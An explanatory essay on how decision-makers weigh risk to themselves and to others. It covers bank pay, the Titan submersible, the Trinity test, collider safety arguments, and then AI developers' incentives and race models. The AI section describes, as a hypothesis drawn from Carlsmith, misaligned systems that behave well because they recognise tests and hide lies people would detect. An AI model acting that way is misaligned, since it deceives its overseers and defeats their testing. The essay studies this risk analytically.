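Fifteen years after Lehman failed, regulators were still criticizing bankers' pay. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank collapsed. It was then the second-largest bank failure in American history.

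The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that Silicon Valley Bank's managers had taken too much risk without informing the board, and that the board had tied their pay to the wrong incentives, according to Quartz's *The Fed's report on Silicon Valley Bank is out*. KSL's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs, itself in bank failure* reports that pay depended too much on short-term profit and the share price, and not at all on managing risk. Between 2018 and 2021 the parent company's profit doubled and its share price nearly tripled. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about a year.

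A review that starts from a failure will usually find fault with the pay, but many banks that survived also reward profits and a rising share price. The missing risk officer is at least as good an explanation, since it suggests that managers did not see the danger clearly. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank and had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

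### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Reformers have mostly proposed deferral, which makes executives wait before they can sell shares or collect bonuses, and clawbacks, which make them return money the firm has already paid. Bebchuk and colleagues favour both. Bhagat and Bolton would pay all bonuses in shares and share options that executives could not cash in until two to four years after leaving the firm.

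Bear Stearns and Lehman already used deferral, generally making executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This did little to stop the selling, because most of the top executives had been there so long that another year's shares became available every year. Lehman also gave its executives options that they could exercise early if the share price reached certain targets, so better short-term results let them cash in sooner. It granted some in February 2000 with a waiting period of four and a half years, but the price rose so fast that executives could exercise all of them within the year.

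In the earlier example, deferring the whole $20 million bonus for five years would eventually add $100 million to what the executive loses if the firm fails. The highest risk of failure he could profitably take would fall from about 17% to about 9%, still far above the shareholders' 2%. To lower it to 2%, he would need 50 years of bonuses at stake, or $1 billion. Cayne's shares were worth about 54 times his largest bonus, and Bear Stearns still failed. The results for other banks are no more encouraging. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that chief executives received about 40% of their 2006 bonuses in shares, which they generally could not sell for several years.

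Even if Bear Stearns and Lehman had clawed back every bonus since 2000, their top executives would still have been ahead by about $337 million and $249 million respectively, because most of their money came from selling shares. Clawbacks also apply only in specified circumstances. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2022 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to recover bonuses based on accounts they later have to correct. It doesn't apply to a bank that reports its results accurately and then fails because of a bad bet.

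Bhagat and Bolton's plan would have covered the share sales, including those that earned Fuld $461 million. But shares stop deterring an executive from taking risks once they are nearly worthless, because he has little left to lose and may gamble to recover their value. Bhagat and Bolton therefore also want banks to rely less on borrowed money, so that the shares keep some value for longer. Like Bebchuk and colleagues, they argue from how incentives ought to work, and neither study tests whether banks that adopted such rules became less likely to fail.

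Even a very strict rule affects only an executive who sees the danger. If he has $1 billion locked up in the firm and believes the chance of ruin is 0.1% a year, his expected loss is $1 million a year, and he will still take the gamble for a $20 million bonus.

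## The Titan submersible and the Trinity test: when the decision-makers' own lives were at risk

Some decision-makers stand to lose their lives, not just a deferred bonus. Stockton Rush, who ran the American company OceanGate, was piloting its experimental submersible *Titan* to the wreck of the *Titanic* on 18 June 2023 when the hull imploded, killing him, a *Titanic* expert and three paying passengers. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb had asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, which would have killed them too.

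### The warnings about the *Titan*

Two American agencies investigated the implosion. Their reports, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) and the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), largely agree about the engineering. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

The *Titanic* lies about 3,800 metres down. Submersibles that dive that deep usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. Rush wanted a lighter craft that could carry five people and launch from many kinds of ship, so OceanGate used a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The company first planned to have an independent body certify the design, but Rush later called that too expensive.

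In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations reported that the ends cut from the first hull showed gaps between the layers of carbon fibre. Rush recorded a conversation in which he acknowledged that the director had serious concerns about the craft's safety. OceanGate fired the director four days later, and sued him after he complained to the workplace safety regulator. Dozens of people in the submersible industry signed a letter warning that the company's approach could end in catastrophe. They never formally sent it, but one signatory told investigators that Rush had received it.

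In December 2018 Rush took the *Titan* down to 3,939 metres alone. The following April he took three people to 3,760 metres. One of them, an experienced submersible pilot, heard noises like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down and asked what would make him stop. Rush replied that he wanted up to five more dives to gather data.

Six weeks after the April dive, an OceanGate pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull. The director of engineering had already refused to approve that summer's trips to the *Titanic*, and he now said the hull was beyond safe repair. A former manager told the Coast Guard that Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate told customers it had called off the trips because of trouble with the support ship, and it fired the director of engineering in July. But after a pressure test that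 autumn, the company accepted that the hull could no longer reach the *Titanic*, and built another.

### The bang on dive 80

OceanGate's analysts predicted that the second hull could withstand the pressure at 7,500 metres. A one-third-scale model imploded at the equivalent of 2,800 metres, and the company stopped a test of another at 2,500 metres because the sensors showed it was about to fail. Engineers blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and changed the method, building the wall from five layers cured one after another and glued together. They never tested a model made this way, but they tested the finished hull to the equivalent of 4,200 metres, and in 2021 and 2022 it made 13 successful trips to the *Titanic*.

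Rush relied on sensors to detect when the hull was wearing out. Some picked up the sound of cracking fibres, and others measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. If the system detected 30 cracks during a dive, it showed the pilot a yellow warning, and at 50 it signalled him to abort.

On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* came up from its 80th dive (counting dives with its first hull), people inside it and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Staff and passengers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Sensors had recorded a burst of cracking and a sudden jump in strain. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The *Titan* reached the wreck twice more that month.

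OceanGate had plotted the strain on the hull against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB plotted strain against depth and found that the hull had behaved differently near the surface on every dive after the bang, which suggested that some of its layers had separated. The alarm gave no warning because OceanGate had based its thresholds on hulls and models that were made by other methods and cracked differently. The company then left the *Titan* outdoors for part of a Canadian winter and towed it about 2,900 nautical miles through open sea in 2023. The NTSB thinks the hull was damaged further before its last dive but could not establish the cause.

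The agencies disagree about how much the company understood. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged. The U.S. Coast Guard wrote that Rush chose to ignore the warnings and accepted the risk, but elsewhere it said the company might have misunderstood the readings or never reviewed them. The Coast Guard also found that Rush left the director of engineering post vacant for the 2023 season, so nobody could refuse approval as the first director had in 2019. According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, the Coast Guard's board concluded that Rush had been negligent and might have faced criminal charges if he had lived.

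### What Rush's presence on board shows

Rush almost certainly did not believe that the *Titan* was likely to kill him. He had made its first crewed dive to the *Titanic*'s depth alone, and in the year before his death he advanced OceanGate $1.85 million of his own money. By contrast, the company's first director of engineering, who had designed the first version of the *Titan*, said he would not dive in it because he did not trust the people who operated it.

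Rush's decision to board the Titan is weaker evidence about whether he knowingly accepted a smaller risk. Climbers and test pilots knowingly accept some chance of death, and Rush may have too. His decision is also little evidence of whether he had good reasons for his confidence. Firing critics and leaving the engineering post empty would be wilful blindness only if he suspected that the engineers were right. He may have thought they were wrong and would only delay him.

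The company's finances gave Rush a motive to think so. OceanGate was so short of money by 2023 that it asked employees to go without pay for a while, and it spent passengers' fees on running costs as soon as it received them. W in the earlier formula was close to zero, so the company had little to lose by gambling. The risk to Rush's own life should have outweighed that, and it would have if he had thought the danger was serious.

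The cognitive explanation therefore fits Rush best. He had some reason to trust his sensors, since they had warned of failure in the second model test and the company had retired the first hull partly because of their readings. But the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that nobody had shown that the alarm would consistently sound early enough for the *Titan* to surface, which took about two and a half hours from the wreck.

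The Titan's 13 successful trips were weak evidence of safety, like the shuttle's safe flights before *Challenger*. Even if each trip had a 10% chance of disaster, there would be about a one-in-four chance that all 13 went safely. Each dive could also weaken the hull for the next.

The passengers had less information than Rush did. They signed waivers that called the craft experimental and mentioned death, but OceanGate usually had them sign only after they had paid and travelled to the port. It had also hidden the 2019 crack from its customers. Passengers could reasonably have been reassured that the chief executive was coming too, but Rush's fear for his own life could protect them only from dangers he believed in.

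The company did not survive him for long. OceanGate suspended operations in July 2023, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Rush's critics could not persuade him to take the danger seriously enough. At the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, one of the project's physicists warned of a danger and his colleagues investigated it.

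In 1942 Edward Teller calculated that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the bomb was built, travelled to Michigan to discuss the idea with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes Hans Bethe as an authority on fusion. Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

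Further calculations by Emil Konopinski, Bethe and Teller settled the matter well enough for the project to go ahead with Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, explains why the physicists thought the test was safe, but it dates from 1946, so nobody could have read it before the test.

Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse, which releases energy and heats the surrounding gas. The reaction would spread through the air if each newly heated patch gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it.

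The main energy loss comes from electrons, which take some of the hot nuclei's energy and give off radiation when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rates of energy gain from fusion and energy loss through radiation at a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a figure, they used the value that made ignition more likely. Even when they assumed that nuclei fused every time they touched, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

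They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrinks as the air gets hotter, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report as saying that it falls to only about 1.6. But that figure applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. By the report's figures, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature. That would take the energy from completely fissioning well over 1,000 tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

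Even with a bomb that large, light would collide with electrons in the big ball of hot air and carry off still more of their energy, an effect that Compton himself had discovered in the 1920s. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that this energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible. The report ended less confidently, stating that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable".

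### Compton's three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a 1959 magazine article. In her well-known account, he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt Buck's account. In a memoir published three years earlier, Compton had set a far stricter standard, writing that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity. LA-602 contains no probability, and its ratio of energy losses to gains cannot be converted into odds. Bethe thought the danger was never real. Someone may have mentioned a figure in conversation, or Buck may have misunderstood what Compton told her.

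If Compton did insist on a limit of three in a million, he was thinking about everyone else, because his own chance of dying would have been smaller than risks that people routinely take. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting anyone born later.

### Who decided and who was not asked

A few physicists in a secret military project settled the question among themselves. They did not consult Congress, the public, or people in other countries, who would also have died if the atmosphere had ignited. Nautilus reports that LA-602 remained classified until 1973, so for 27 years outside physicists could not check it.

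Secrecy was easier to defend in 1942, when Germany might have been building its own bomb. Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so although the Americans were still at war with Japan, they no longer had to fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

The physicists' own exposure may have made them more careful, although they would have had good reason to check even if only strangers had been in danger. They did the work seriously and apparently got the right answer, but that did not give anyone else a say. A person who shares a risk with billions of others has a reason to find out how large it is, but he may value the project far more than they do and so accept a risk that they would refuse.

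### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists later faced similar fears about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and this time they published their calculations. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examined the safety arguments for two colliders.

At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, the main worry was that a collision might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. An influential study used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

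That study reached its answer in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study calculated. The collider had been running for five years when the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is not the evidence of safety it seems to be. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

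The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a different fear, that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this fear with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If black holes were both stable and neutral, any kind able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

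Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk. They published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of a chance of less than 1 in 10^40. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small.

Ord and colleagues express the problem as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

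P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, flawed reasoning adds a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

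Ord and colleagues calculated how safe the Large Hadron Collider would have to be to keep the expected death toll below 1,000. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument like the collider's in 10,000 were seriously wrong, the chance of disaster when the argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low, and concluded that the safety report should not settle whether the collider was safe.

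The weak point in Ord and colleagues' argument, as they admit, is that nobody knows P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a safety argument does not by itself make the feared event likely. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw, but their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original one. Critics also objected that nobody can completely rule out disaster from dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to cause disaster. Their argument shows that a figure such as 1 in 10^40 is meaningless as an estimate of the real risk, but it is much weaker evidence that the collider was dangerous.

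A safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail for it to be wrong, and when outsiders can criticize those arguments. The collider physicists did both, whereas the Los Alamos physicists could show their work only to people with security clearance. The public still had no vote on whether to switch on either collider.

LA-602 called a chain reaction in the air impossible, so any remaining risk came from the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. If that chance was 1 in 1,000, and the chance of ignition given a mistake was also 1 in 1,000, the total risk was one in a million, within Compton's supposed limit. If the chance of a mistake was 1 in 100, the total was ten in a million, more than three times the limit. Experts at Los Alamos did make a serious mistake before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954. They expected an explosion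 of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

Fear for one's own life does little to expose mistakes like these, because someone who trusts the safety argument has no reason to be afraid. Rush argued that the sensors would warn him in time. Suppose he had allowed a 10% chance that they would not, and a 5% chance on each dive that the hull would then fail. His risk of dying would have been 0.5% a dive, or about 6% over 13 trips to the *Titanic*. He could have tested the argument without risking anyone's life by building another scale model the same way as the final hull and crushing it in a laboratory to see whether the alarm went off.

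## Would self-interest stop an AI developer from deploying a system that threatens everyone?

Stockton Rush boarded the *Titan* because he trusted it, and the Los Alamos physicists went ahead with Trinity because they trusted their calculations. An AI company could face a similar decision about a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case, a very capable misaligned system would kill people or permanently disempower them, including the company's own staff. Many people doubt that anyone would release such a system.

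### The case that developers would hold back

Misaligned systems usually make poor products. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, accepts this. If developers could not stop cleaning robots from killing people's cats, he wrote, we should expect them to struggle to sell the robots rather than expect many cats to die.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organizations to give an AI system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them or ignore traffic laws, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it.

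Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is from self-driving cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures. Other reporting partly supports them. Scientific American reports that Cruise had no chief safety officer, and Semafor reports that Google took so long to put its cars into wide commercial use because it feared a public backlash.

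But four companies are a small sample, and some of the punishment came from regulators. Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Critics have accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects, but it is still in business. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Tesla now runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on markets alone either. They point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did until regulation made them pay for the harm. They also describe social media as a case where the market failed. A car crash is easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to people. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers have little reason to prevent harms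 spread across society because they don't bear the cost.

A developer can profit from ignoring safety if it is unlikely to be caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its customers. If ignoring safety doubles a developer's speed, its market share against one careful rival rises from a half to two-thirds, unless it is found out. Ignoring safety is then more profitable on average whenever the chance of being found out is below 25%, even if safety work costs no money.

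Some safety researchers are more optimistic because they expect developers to notice problems early. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has argued that progress will probably be gradual, so problems will appear in weaker systems first, and that developers will then fix them properly. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, argued similarly in 2020 that people would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in horrible and confusing ways.

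AI developers want to live, which gives them a reason not to deploy a system that threatens everyone. Carlsmith compares them to people who create a doomsday virus, all of whom have a strong incentive to make sure it never gets out. Most of the companies in earlier sections put other people in danger, so self-interest gave them less reason to be careful.

Market discipline works by letting some companies fail so that others learn from them, which is little help if the first serious failure destroys everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very powerful company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it". They consider such concentrated power a bigger problem than the accident, and they call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Anyone who agrees that the danger is probably not real has less need to argue that self-interest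 will prevent it.

### How a dangerous system could seem safe

Carlsmith points out that a decision to deploy depends on what the decision-makers believe as well as on what they stand to gain or lose. He doesn't expect anyone to release a system that keeps misbehaving in the laboratory, but he worries about one that is useful and behaves well in every test, yet would seek power in some situation the tests did not cover. Developers would find it harder to leave such a system unused the better it performed.

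In one thought experiment, scientists have engineered a species of chimpanzee to be cleverer than humans. The chimps work for food and entertainment and don't care about people, but they can design vaccines and win elections. In the middle of a pandemic, many people would want to use them despite the risk, and anyone who refused would lose out to competitors who used them.

A system might also behave well in tests because it recognizes them. A system with the goal of gaining influence over the world has a reason to seem safe if it understands that its developers won't release it otherwise. This weakens Shah's argument, which works best for problems that developers can see. Carlsmith adds that developers may fix only the symptom of a problem. For example, penalizing a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. As systems get better at predicting what people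 will notice, visible failures should become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem.

A developer can deploy a dangerous system without bad motives if his tests understate the risk. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10% and the tests lead him to believe it is 0.01%. His fear of death will then count for a thousandth of what it should. The cognitive explanation applies here as it did to Rush, who died because he trusted his sensors.

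The number of developers also matters. If ten companies can each build a dangerous system, each has a 95% chance of recognizing the danger, and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will miss it. Companies that use the same tests are more likely to reach the same conclusion, whether it is right or wrong.

Even a well-informed developer may reasonably think their own decision adds little risk. But a hundred deployments that each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 9.5%.

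Some people knowingly risk death when the reward is large enough. Carlsmith notes that people have risked their lives for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery. He expects that some developers might knowingly accept a significant risk of their own death, though probably not an overwhelming one.

Carlsmith concedes that drug companies compete to be first to market without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, lawsuits and customers prevent it. Merck's handling of Vioxx shows that these protections can fail, but no drug company can legally skip testing to beat a competitor. Carlsmith concludes that whether AI companies will neglect safety is an empirical question that abstract models cannot settle.

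### What it would take to stop a selfish developer

Carlsmith mostly considers developers who do not recognize the danger. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace gives two reasons why someone who does recognize it, and wants humanity to survive, might go ahead anyway.

First, people may accept a shared risk for private gain. Grace imagines someone who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes that AI lawyers are gradually taking power away from humanity, and he cares about that, but his own case makes almost no difference, so he chooses the AI and saves $9,900. She also imagines a developer with the largest model yet built, who thinks there is a 1% chance that this is the model that will prove dangerous. Cancelling the project would badly damage his career. He deploys the model because he values humanity's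 future more than his career, but less than ten times as much.

Her second reason is a failure of coordination. If others will deploy dangerous systems anyway, a developer gives up just as much by holding back but does less to protect humanity.

A short formula combines the two. Let B be what the decision-maker gains by deploying, p the chance of catastrophe that the deployment adds, q the chance that a rival would cause a catastrophe anyway, and V what the decision-maker would lose in one. He deploys if

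B > p(1 − q)V

If p is 1% and there are no dangerous rivals, a developer stops only if V is more than 100 times B, so Grace's developer is far from stopping. If p is still 1% but q is 80%, V must be more than 500 times B.

Delay weakens the incentive further. Grace notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that led to it, so the developer can enjoy the benefits first. At the 8% discount rate used in earlier examples, a loss 30 years away counts for a tenth as much as an immediate one. V would then have to be 1,000 times B even without rivals.

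A weakness of the formula is that it treats q as fixed. A company that holds back may persuade others to do the same, which lowers q. Conversely, five developers might each be willing to stop if they were alone, but go ahead because each expects the other four to. A high estimate of q is also convenient for anyone who wants to deploy, and hard to disprove.

### Extinction and limited liability

Extinction would cause immense damage, L, but a company's owners can lose only the company's value, W, in their role as owners. That is no more than they would lose in a bankruptcy.

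Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and can gain $50 billion by deploying a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The owners' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so their expected net gain is $40 billion. They would refuse only if the risk were above 5%. If there were an 80% chance that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway, that threshold would rise to 25%.

Most shareholders should strongly oppose this deal, because their own lives would be at risk too. An ordinary saver with $10,000 of the company's shares would gain $500. The economist Charles Jones values the life of a typical American aged 40 at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, or 200 times the saver's gain. Even with q at 80%, it is worth $20,000. But small shareholders do not decide what an AI company deploys,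 and they may never hear about the risk. The danger comes from managers who pursue a higher share price as if shareholders could lose only their investment.

Suppose a deployment would raise the value of a company's shares by 5% but carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. A founder with $10 billion of shares would gain $500 million, and would refuse only if he valued his life and everything else he would lose at more than $50 billion. But someone with $10 billion has little use for another $500 million, so the size of the gain doesn't necessarily make founders more willing to take the risk. Jones argues that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. A founder who goes ahead is more likely to be motivated by something other than money, such as being first, curing diseases, or keeping the technology out of a rival's hands.

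The private loss is still far smaller than the social loss. If each living person's life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $820 trillion, more than 16,000 times the company's gain.

### Racing models

Competition can raise B as well as q, since a company that falls behind may lose its customers and investors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition in "Racing to the precipice". In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. More safety makes a team slower, and the fastest team wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

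A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does. The number e, for "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone can see that one team leads by Δ, measured so that full safety costs one unit of speed. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can draw level by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore lets the leader win as long as

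s ≤ Δ / e

A team with a lead of 0.2 can maintain full safety if e is 0.2, but only 40% safety if e is 0.5. If e is 1, it can maintain only 20% safety, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team with no rivals would always choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know how capable they and their rivals are.

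Every team in this model fully understands the danger and would lose everything in a disaster, yet competition still makes them cut back on safety. The model's weakness is that each team chooses only once and cannot respond to what the others do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a race game took more risks when they were losing. The game's payoffs also determine how high the risk must be before safe development gives a player the better expected score. Two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe opponent expects 121.6 points if he avoids a setback that would wipe out his score, so safety is the better choice only if the chance of a setback is at least 51.5%. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe player expects 5.4 points and an unsafe one expects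 68 if he avoids a setback, which raises the threshold to above 92.1%. These thresholds depend on the payoffs the experimenters chose.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies over the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. He takes his starting figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which companies at full speed take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, solely to maximize their combined payoffs, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

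The companies in Gan's model race because each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Forcing each to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, lowers the risk only to 53.6%. If one company slows alone, the others slow only part of the way. Companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. Gan accepts, though, that real companies keep some research private and that publication would also help foreign rivals. Under his model, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

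These figures are illustrations. Gan chose a strength of competition that would make the companies race at the speed in the scenario, so the model cannot be used to predict whether real companies would. When he assumed that the whole period would last less than about 13 months, no strength of competition produced that speed.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result because the companies in its model can watch each other and respond. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome among strategies that depend only on how far each company and safety research have progressed. At intermediate levels, the companies may race or keep pace with safety, depending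 on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and self-interest alone makes them slow down.

The risk has to be quite high before these companies hold back, however, because a disaster costs them only their future profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety. In the simplest version of the model, racing is the better choice for both unless the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. At 4% a year, they would have about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years and would still expect to earn more by racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to society. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable systems, since a company can then build a lead before its rival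 reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, by contrast, knowing more about rivals increased the danger.

### If AI could make people live longer

So far B has been money, status or market share. It could also be a longer life, in which case the developer risks some years of life to gain others. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which American Economic Review: Insights published in 2024, Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. He assumes that successful AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year:

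| How quickly extra income loses its value (γ) | Highest acceptable risk, same death rate | Highest acceptable risk, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The higher γ is, the less people gain from additional income as they grow richer. Even infinite income would justify a risk of death of at most 7.1% when γ is 2, and 2.6% when γ is 3. The prospect of longer lives would justify a larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way as extra income.

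Most of that change follows from simple arithmetic. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and that society discounts the future at another 1%. A life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at today's value. If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 66.7 years. The gamble on longer lives is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × 66.7 > 50

where δ is the risk of extinction. This holds whenever δ is below 25%, before counting any increase in income. Jones himself called the size of the effect a surprise, according to SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*.

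Jones admits he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction would be far worse. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would halve the death rate, as he assumes, or whether safer kinds of medical research could do the same.

Jones's model assumes that one planner decides for everybody. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". In practice, a few companies may decide, and they need not weigh everyone's interests. Binder (2021) concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

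Bostrom goes much further than Jones in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below

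1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

In the deployment formula, V is now the 40 years a person would lose and B is the 1,360 years he could gain, so V can no longer be 100 times B. A developer who believed Bostrom's figures and thought only of his own lifespan would have a reason to deploy a system he knew was very dangerous.

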